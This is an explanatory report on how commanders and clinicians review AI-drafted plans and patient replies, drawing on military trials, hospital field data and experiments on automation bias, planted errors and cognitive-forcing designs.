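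The Pentagon has run controlled comparisons of this sort before. According to Breaking Defense, several commands took part in a single-blind test of a new AI logistics tool during an exercise called GIDE 9, with one team of staff officers using the tool and another working without it. This design can measure whether a tool helps, and planting errors in the tool's output would let it test whether officers defer to the tool when it is wrong.

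### Army and allied trials

The Army's COA-GPT revises its plans as officers comment. *COA-GPT* (2024) shows how the program responds to instructions, but not how often an officer would have given any, because the researchers standardised the comments to make the comparison fair. The first comment told the software to make both aviation units engage the enemy's aviation, and the second told it which unit should control a particular bridge and how to split the others. The Army has since taken COA-GPT to Fort Irwin in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), which says the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

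At the Army's staff college, 32 students used an AI-enabled wargame to test courses of action and completed nine turns in a day, about five times the usual number. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the tool, said in the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the most valuable lesson was not to accept the first answer. That is encouraging, but a commander who receives the finished tool usually hasn't seen the early failures that its builders saw.

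An allied experiment came closer to measuring how people treat the advice. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), working for the simulation company CAE and Britain's defence laboratory, reported it in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. In the simulation, participants protected a sensitive site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. One language model wrote an overall plan that participants never saw directly. A second turned that plan into suggested next steps within about ten seconds of a change in the situation, and a third answered questions.

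Each participant faced five threats in ten minutes in the easy version and fourteen in the hard one, both with and without the assistant. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and recorded their interactions with the assistant. Its suggestions were credible, but participants engaged with them relatively little and did not perform measurably better. Reading the suggestions distracted participants, especially when they were busy, and this lowered their trust in the system.

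These participants may have ignored the assistant because they had no time to read it, rather than out of algorithm aversion. Sending a guard to a lost civilian is also an easy decision without help. The ten participants were CAE employees with no military experience, and the models were from 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how a brigade staff would treat a current model. Its most useful finding is that even sound advice can use up attention.

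### Five hours of reading

The volume of options in DASH-2 creates a similar problem for commanders. A commander who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to read the 300 options for a single problem, and 100 hours to read one vendor's output for all 20 problems, which the software produced in one hour. Even at ten seconds per option, each problem would take 50 minutes.

The list therefore has to be shortened before it reaches the commander. If a program shows the commander the best three of 300 options, it has already eliminated 297, and the commander makes the final choice by eliminating two more.

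The Air Force describes this arrangement as intended. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in forming the decision, from a human on the loop. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations, then triages, prioritises and sequences them for a person "who will then just make some final decisions". Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trials, says in the same article that the human will always be the final decision-maker. His statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because it would also be true of a human on the loop.

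Human staffs filter options too. A staff that presents three courses of action has usually discarded others and failed to think of some. Frost argues that the software lets battle managers consider more options faster. A good filter might well bring forward an unusual plan that a tired staff would have missed. But a commander can ask a plans officer what the staff discarded and why. With software, the commander can find this out only if somebody has kept the discarded options and can explain the ranking.

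Filters can also make errors more common among the plans a commander sees. Suppose 90 of the 300 options are flawed because the software ignored cloud, which makes some of them look better than they are. Ten percent of the sound plans score above 8 out of 10, but 40 percent of the flawed ones do. The commander sees only plans that score above 8:

sound plans shown: 210 × 0.10 = 21

flawed plans shown: 90 × 0.40 = 36

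In this example, which uses invented numbers, 63 percent of the options on the screen are flawed, compared with 30 percent of all the options. The effect would disappear if the flaw were unrelated to the score. It is likely whenever the software leaves out a drawback, because plans with that drawback then score better than they should.

The top three options may also be nearly the same plan, differing only in the tanker aircraft. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which describes software for ground combat, lists among its unanswered research questions how best to group results for a decision-maker.

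The Army brigade at Fort Polk avoided some of this by leaving courses of action to its staff. Its tools still let it send a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's order. Colonel Bell told Breaking Defense that this left more time for wargaming. For this brigade, faster drafting may have led to more scrutiny of the plan.

Even so, the brigade depended on AI to filter information earlier in the process. Its drones and units sent in more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and AI processed all of them. At a minute each, one person would need about 42 hours to read a day's reports. The officers wrote their own plans, but software had helped select the information they had about the enemy.

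### Weights that choose the plan

A filter needs a rule for what counts as best, commonly a weighted score. Suppose a commander has two plans, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed, losses and simplicity. A higher score for losses means fewer casualties.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Weights favouring speed | Weights favouring fewer losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Losses | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
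| Simplicity | 6 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the first set of weights, plan A wins:

A = (9 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.3) + (6 × 0.2) = 6.9

B = (5 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.2) = 6.3

With the second set, plan B wins:

A = (9 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.2) = 5.9

B = (5 × 0.3) + (8 × 0.5) + (7 × 0.2) = 6.9

As in the bridge example, changing only the weights reverses the recommendation, so whoever drafts them can settle the choice. If the weight on simplicity stays at 0.2, the two plans tie when speed has a weight of 0.425 and losses 0.375. Raising the weight on speed from 0.42 to 0.43 therefore changes the recommendation from B to A, and few commanders could say which of those weights better reflects what they want.

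If one plan were better on all three criteria, it would win under any positive weights. But when plans involve a trade-off, the recommendation depends on how much time is worth how many casualties. That is a question for the commander, but a table that reports "6.9 to 6.3" makes the answer look like a calculation.

A commander who sees both plans can at least object to the weights. In a list of 300, the weights also determine which plans the commander sees. If the software gives speed a high weight and displays only the top few plans, plan B may not appear, and a commander who would gladly accept a slower attack to save lives cannot choose it.

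The software may also supply the criteria for comparing options. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces reportedly used against Iran, users compare strike options by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Because a computer can easily calculate all three, users may give them more weight than considerations that are harder to quantify, such as how an ally will view the strike.

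### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has begun to field similar tools without waiting for data on how people review their output. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The commands responsible for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America are partners in the project. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system doesn't autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The department promises testing and oversight throughout development and fielding.

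The announcement does not specify how many options a commander will see, who sets the ranking, or whether anyone will record the rejected options. A commander could personally approve every strike, as promised, and still choose only from the options the agents had proposed.

Supervising the agents may also be difficult. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official with no direct link to Agent Network says offices across the department are enthusiastically building their own agents. The official calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and says governing them all will be nearly impossible.

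GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for language models, is meant for more ordinary work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users within two months, according to Chomsky's *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*. Months earlier, a senior official had said that less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's workforce, or fewer than 50,000 people, used AI on the job. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who tried the platform once counts as a user, but staff seem to have quickly become less reluctant to try the tools.

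On 31 August 2026 the platform added ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy and logistics. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials said they don't want the platform's models used for combat. OpenAI said that its work with the department pairs powerful tools with "meaningful human judgment" in high-stakes decisions. Planning may be hard to separate from combat, though, because an unclassified logistics plan can determine which operations are possible months later.

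Richards and Arrington expect such tools to make headquarters smaller, with fewer people producing information and more expertise per officer. They warn that cutting too deeply would leave a staff fragile in combat. It could also leave fewer people able to notice that a plan relies on an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, or to write an alternative when the commander rejects it. They propose that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for staffs built around AI. Such a headquarters could keep every draft alongside the order its commander signed.

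## Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients

Since 2023, some medical-record systems have used a language model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. A clinician reads the draft, edits or discards it, and sends a reply under their own name. Hospitals keep the patient's message, the draft and the final reply. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 146,681 such sets from about three months at Stanford's clinics for their study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. No armed force seems to have published anything comparable.

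A clinician reviewing a draft reply, like a commander reviewing a draft order, is responsible for text that someone or something else wrote. Both usually have more work waiting and may not notice what the draft leaves out. But a typical reply to a patient is only about fifty words long and has one reviewer, who loses almost nothing by ignoring the draft.

### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulated exercise. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child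 with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. The average miss rate is worse than the 40 percent rate at which airline pilots accepted a poor route, though the tasks have little in common.

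These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without catching its error. If at least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, then at least four physicians per faulty draft edited the text and left the error in. A headquarters that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly concluded that those physicians had checked the draft carefully.

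The West Point study could detect only commission errors, but two of the drafts in Biro's study could lead to omission errors, because nothing in them prompted the physician to think of a clot or diabetes. To catch the problem, the physician had to go back to the patient's message and assess it independently.

Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted them and 15 considered them safe to use. Since only one physician had avoided sending an error, at least 14 of those 15 had sent one. They were rating the drafts as a whole, however, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. Still, users can be content with a tool while missing most of its serious mistakes, so a favourable survey of staff officers would be weak evidence that their drafts were safe.

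All the physicians worked from drafts, so it is hard to say how much the drafts were to blame. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without them. The researchers suggest that a series of sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention overwork and the difficulty of seeing another diagnosis after reading a plausible one. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

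### In real clinics, most drafts went unused

Field data from the United States seem to point the other way. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists could start a reply from a blank page or from a draft by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On average, each clinician chose the draft 20 percent of the time. Those who answered many messages tended to use drafts less, so the group used only about 14 percent of all available drafts. The clinicians reported less mental strain, but their replies took as long as before.

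*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4 percent of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the rate from 12 to 20 percent, which suggests that the quality of the drafts partly explained their low use. The software also drafted answers to messages that needed none. Nobody replied to about 80 percent of the messages.

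Chen and colleagues sampled 1,570 of Stanford's drafts from October 2024 to January 2025 and found that clinicians had used 132 of them, or 8 percent. The sample covered more specialties than the pilot, so this doesn't necessarily mean that use had fallen.

The Stanford sample contains some evidence that clinicians were fairly good at avoiding bad drafts. The researchers had a language model look for errors, and it found 0.27 per draft among those the clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The researchers add that the used drafts had relatively more of the subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. That is plausible, but the difference for that error was 1.1 percentage points, which amounts to one or two errors at most because the 132 used drafts contained only 36 errors.

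The same sample could also be read as evidence of undue distrust. The model detected no error in 1,263 of the 1,570 drafts. Even if clinicians used only drafts from this group, they discarded 1,131 of them, or 79 percent of all the drafts they discarded.

Calling this algorithm aversion would go too far, because the model missed many errors. A physician who checked 100 of the messages found errors in 57, while the model found errors in 36. Even a correct draft may not be worth using. A doctor who only needs to say that a prescription is on its way can type that faster than they can read a paragraph about it.

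These clinicians were also using models that are now several generations old. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared draft replies to 51 messages from patients to cancer doctors. Clinicians rated drafts from two systems that the hospital ran itself above drafts from the tool built into Epic's medical records software, and thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. Use rates from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how often clinicians would accept a good draft today.

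### Survival among drafts offered and drafts used

The same records can make a draft look very influential or nearly irrelevant, depending on what is counted. A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), followed 100 clinicians at a large academic hospital who sent 919 replies between March and June 2024. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58 percent). In 227 of these, the final reply matched at least a tenth of the draft by one measure of word overlap, and the median reply in that group kept 86 percent of the draft's words.

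Someone who counts only the drafts that clinicians really used would report a survival rate of 86 percent. Someone who counts every draft the software offered gets a much lower figure:

survival among drafts offered = (share of drafts used) × (survival among drafts used)

(227 / 919) × 0.86 ≈ 0.21

Clinicians kept about 21 percent of the drafted text. This estimate is rough because it treats a median as an average and counts everything in the other 692 drafts as discarded. The median covers only drafts that a clinician had decided were worth using, while the 21 percent measures how much the software contributed to the hospital's correspondence.

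The count of 227 may be too low. The other 302 replies that began from a draft supposedly matched less than a tenth of it, yet by the study's second measure they contained a median of 58 percent of its words. Replies written from a blank page shared 16 percent of their words with the unused draft, presumably because most letters share words like "the" and "you". The 58 percent figure suggests that clinicians kept quite a lot of the draft in many of the 302 replies.

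Word counts also don't measure whether a doctor changed the most important part of a draft. In one of the Dutch examples, a patient with a stomach virus asked when to send in a stool sample, so the main decision was how long to wait. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks, and the doctor told the patient to wait four.

When professionals cannot skip the draft, the two denominators are the same. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine Indian eye surgeons answered common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch. For others, they received an editable draft from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They edited 34 of the 144 drafts and submitted the other 76 percent unchanged.

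| Setting | Could clinicians skip the draft? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford pilot, 2023 | Yes | Used 20% (average per clinician) |
| New York, 2023–24 | Yes | Used 19% |
| Dutch hospital, 2024 | Yes | Started from 58%; kept a substantial match in 25% |
| Stanford sample, 2024–25 | Yes | Used 8% |
| Indian eye surgeons, 2025 | No | Submitted 76% unchanged |

The physicians in the last row had no choice about using the draft, but they were also answering general questions about cataract surgery, which are easier to answer from a template than a message about one patient's symptoms. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed some editing. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that a low use rate in a voluntary pilot does not reliably predict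 what would happen if the draft were compulsory.

One of the eye surgeons left unchanged a draft that told patients they could wash their hair after one week. He would have said two, but he thought the draft was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, but a default effect seems more likely because the surgeon did not trust the draft's figure over his own. A colleague of the surgeon worried about a slower effect, saying that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

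The drafts do seem to have helped patients, though. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rated 14 of the unaided answers as harmful, compared with seven of those written by editing a draft directly. The unaided answers averaged only 90 characters, so some of the gap may come from busy surgeons typing as little as possible. Keeping most of a draft can therefore be a good result if the surgeon would otherwise write a hurried reply.

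### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

In July 2026 Dartmouth College announced a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. In one example from the announcement, a 32-year-old woman had constant nausea while taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, and a physician replaced that suggestion with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

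*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. It does not report any physician editing a draft. The study used 144,000 of the conversations as training data and drew its tests from the remaining 2,000. Because the hospital did not allow the models to be used on live messages, the study estimates how much a clinician would have to change a draft to turn it into their own reply, not how much they would change in practice. By this measure, the draft given to the eye surgeon with the two-week rule would have needed an edit, although he did not make one.

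By this estimate, the best models would save clinicians about 25 or 26 percent of the work of writing. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would save 24 percent. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a colleague's draft was no closer than a model's to what the clinician would have written.

Clinicians' own replies had so little in common with the AI drafts that a clinician who keeps 86 percent of a draft has probably sent something quite different from what they would have written. This inference is tentative because it combines results from two hospitals and two measures.

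About 36 percent of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2 percent of drafts from models without special instructions. Medical assessments appeared in 89 percent of the models' drafts and 34 percent of clinicians' replies. A physician who edits such a draft starts from an assessment, even when it may have been better to ask the patient for more information. Staff officers could face the same problem if software fills a gap in the division's order with an assumption instead of asking the division what it meant. Further training made questions far more common in the models' drafts, so developers can reduce this problem.

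### Assisted replies resembled the draft

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, compared doctors' replies with and without an AI draft at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Six cancer doctors each answered 26 invented patient messages without a draft, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 more. The researchers did not tell them who or what had written the drafts.

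The physicians' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The researchers also sorted the content into ten categories, such as education, self-care and instructions to come in for an examination. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from that of the unaided replies (p < 0.0001) but not from that of the drafts (p = 0.81). A high p-value doesn't prove that two sets are identical, but the edited replies were plainly closer to the AI drafts than to the unaided replies.

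Unaided doctors were more likely to tell a patient to come in, or to say what they themselves would do next. The AI drafts had more patient education and self-care advice, and the edited replies mostly followed the drafts. The evidence is weaker for the most worrying change, a drop in advice to seek urgent care. In the study's preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), the drop was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

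Doctors also agreed with one another more when they worked from the same draft. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. It was 0.10 for unaided replies and 0.52 for edited AI drafts. The higher agreement could be an improvement, since patients with the same problem should perhaps get similar advice. But two doctors who start from the same draft will agree even when it is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the advice is right.

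The Boston researchers ask whether doctors used the software to express their own assessments or adopted the software's. Their results suggest that the doctors adopted the software's assessment for a good part of the content. The doctors still kept some control. They judged that 11 of 156 drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could cause death. According to the preprint, they made larger changes where they saw more potential for harm. They noticed those problems, whereas Biro's physicians mostly missed the problems in their drafts.

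In 31 percent of cases in the preprint, the doctors believed that a person had written the draft, and they edited those drafts less. They may have been more critical of text they thought a machine had written, or the weaker drafts may have sounded more like a machine's.

### Wrong diagnoses given to AI-trained physicians

Many organisations respond to concerns about deference to AI with training. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had already been trained. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. Half the physicians received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions in which the researchers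 had inserted serious mistakes.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians who could see flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for those with sound advice. The advice was flawed in three of the six cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the overall drop of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points in the flawed cases. The newsletter gives the difference as 14 points, perhaps after a statistical adjustment that it doesn't mention.

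The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the software did not fully protect these physicians. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show that the training was useless. It also does not show what the physicians would have scored without AI, so the gap could come partly from good advice raising one group's scores and partly from bad advice lowering the other's. AI-Rx goes well beyond the evidence when it concludes that the problem lies in neurobiology and not in education.

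An earlier study of mammograms found a much larger gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. As in the Pakistan study, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so the gap overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice.

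### From the clinic to the headquarters

Whether the reviewer can skip the draft probably matters most to how much of it survives. In the Dutch hospital, replies started from a blank page took a median of 157 seconds in total, compared with 153 seconds for those that kept much of the draft. A staff needs hours to redo an order, so the survival rate in a headquarters is likely to be closer to the eye surgeons' 76 percent than to the 8 or 20 percent at Stanford.

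If Stanford's clinicians had been required to start from every draft, they would also have faced more than twice as many errors per draft on average. They discarded most of the faulty drafts, so the ones they used averaged 0.27 detected errors, compared with 0.65 across all the drafts the software offered.

Time pressure probably makes review harder for commanders than for clinicians. The Dutch clinicians spent about 153 seconds on a 54-word reply, including reading the patient's message, or nearly three seconds per word. At that pace, reviewing a 5,000-word order would take almost four hours, about as long as the brigade in the bridge example has to produce the whole order. A commander will have to read much faster or leave parts to others.

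A headquarters does have others. Section chiefs, the executive officer and the commander may all read a draft order, whereas a reply to a patient usually has one reader. Suppose each of them misses an error two-thirds of the time, as Biro's physicians did. If they review independently, the chance that all of them miss it falls quickly:

two reviewers: 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 45%

three reviewers: 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 30%

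Reviewers who read the same draft are unlikely to be that independent. Agreement between doctors in Boston, measured by kappa, rose fivefold when they started from the same draft, and officers might also read less carefully if they expect someone else to catch mistakes. But an artillery officer may notice a problem that an infantry officer would miss. The benefit of extra reviewers depends on whether they bring different knowledge, and Biro's 20 physicians all practised the same kind of medicine.

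Physicians and commanders also learn of their errors at different speeds. A parent whose child gets worse can call the clinic again, though with ketoacidosis the delay may be dangerous. Outdated vaccination advice may never be discovered. In a brigade, the battalions start planning from the order as soon as they receive it, so they are likely to notice a made-up phase line or an impossible movement time before anyone is hurt. They are much less likely to notice a wrong assumption about whether the enemy will blow up the bridge, because their own plans will depend on the same assumption.

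## Experiments on changing how a draft is presented and reviewed

A headquarters can change what its officers see of a draft, when they see it and how long they have to review it. Some of the changes researchers have tested reduced how often people followed bad advice, but the two largest experiments that also measured overall accuracy found no improvement. Both experiments used online workers doing small tasks, so the results show which methods are worth testing with officers but don't establish which ones work in a command post.

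### Facts without a recommendation

One way to reduce a recommendation's influence is to show only the facts behind it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that did this in a simulated battle. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other three versions recommended pairings, showing either a ranked list of all of them, the top three, or only the best one. The recommendations were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another.

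When the software was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than plain facts did, and recommending a single best choice helped most. Recommendations also made decisions faster. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with plain facts.

Participants could see every pairing in the ranked list, but this did not protect them. A headquarters may therefore gain little by showing its commander three courses of action, ranked by the software, instead of one. The drop was also larger with the more reliable software, presumably because people check less when errors are rare. As a drafting tool improves, each remaining error may become more likely to get through.

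Similarly, Crocoll and Coury found in a 1990 air defence task that imperfect software did more damage when it recommended an identification than when it reported only a target's status. Some of this difference may come from the comparison itself, because an unranked list contains fewer claims that can be wrong. But a planner who works from facts alone will still be misled if the software gets a distance wrong.

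Facts also take longer to use than a recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues expect heavy workloads to force armies to automate, and cite Cummings and Guerlain's work on Tomahawk missiles as an example of the strain of supervising several weapons at once. An operator with a dozen missiles in the air may have no time to compare distances. The Australian Army Research Centre also warns, based on its simulations, that people may disregard a tool's information, in which case removing the recommendation would prevent harm but leave the software with no use.

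The method suits a COA comparison better than a draft order. Software can show the hours, fuel and expected losses for each plan and leave out the total score, but an order has to commit the battalions to one plan. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a compromise that Miller proposed in 2023, in which software gives the evidence for and against every option without choosing one. In the bridge example, the software would list the evidence against the road attack even if that attack looked best.

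### Judging before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time.

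In one forcing version, participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison versions showed the advice immediately with an explanation, and one of these also warned participants when the AI's confidence was low. Some participants answered without AI help.

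| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter. It removed only part of the harm, because people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

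Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a headquarters lets its officers vote on a review procedure, they might therefore choose one that protects them less from the system's errors.

The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers to questions with wrong advice from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of a more serious task, in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who dislike effortful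 thinking.

Reading the situation before the draft may help even if the commander writes nothing down. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw an anchor before the background information and others saw it afterwards. The experiment measured the anchor's pull by dividing the distance between estimate and anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower number means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. The paper gives the effect as d = 0.52, although its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79.

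In the bridge example, the draft allows three hours for a crossing that really takes five. If estimates fell between those values, the two averages would correspond to:

draft first: 3 + (0.51 × 2) ≈ 4.0 hours

background first: 3 + (0.68 × 2) ≈ 4.4 hours

The better order gains about twenty minutes and still leaves the estimate more than half an hour short.

Writing down a judgement first has its own risk, because a commander who has written "three hours" may resist a draft that correctly gives five. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before the software shows them anything. The paper describes whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a mistaken first view as an open question. The West Point cadets also answered first, but their study had no group that saw the advice first.

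### More time for the reviewer

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time weakens anchoring. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

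Participants disagreed with the incorrect, reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. The estimate is imprecise, with each additional second raising disagreement by somewhere between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10 percent of the time however long they had, so extra time didn't make them needlessly suspicious. But the AI was right in 21 of all 36 cases (58.3 percent), which leaves seven natural errors among those 28, and participants mostly missed them. Extra time seems to have helped people catch errors they already knew how to recognise. Similarly, an artillery officer with another half hour might find a fault in the fire plan but not in the bridging plan.

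A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving people more time when the AI was less confident in its prediction. One group got 25 seconds when confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group got the same times and also saw whether confidence was low or high. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Group | All cases | AI wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
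| Same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Long and short times assigned at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| More time, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time had almost no effect when participants were given no reason for it, but it helped on the cases it was meant for when they were also shown the AI's confidence. No group saw the confidence without the changed schedule, so the confidence label may have caused most of that improvement. Overall accuracy barely changed in any group.

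The schedule also seems to have caused some undue distrust. When the AI's confidence was high, people given extra time only for doubtful cases agreed with it 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people given the same time for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made people underrate it. Showing people the AI's confidence reduced the problem. A commander who spends an hour on the three doubtful paragraphs of an order might similarly underrate the other forty.

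### Asking what a plan assumes

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a draft plan. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan of a few steps and a text that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The fault carried over into the text, as a wrong assumption in a course of action carries over into the order.

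Participants first judged whether the plan and text were ready to use. One group then picked a step and identified an assumption the AI might have made in it. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave a final judgement and written feedback.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the what-if group accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no question. Asking both questions had no clear benefit. The questions did not significantly change the workload participants reported. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it had the worst result.

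The paper's adjusted analysis is hard to reconcile with these results. It reports that the assumption question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, although the group that got it had the highest raw accuracy. It also reports higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally counted mistakes as successes, and the assumption question would then have raised the odds of accurate feedback. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the question reduces overreliance is promising but unproven.

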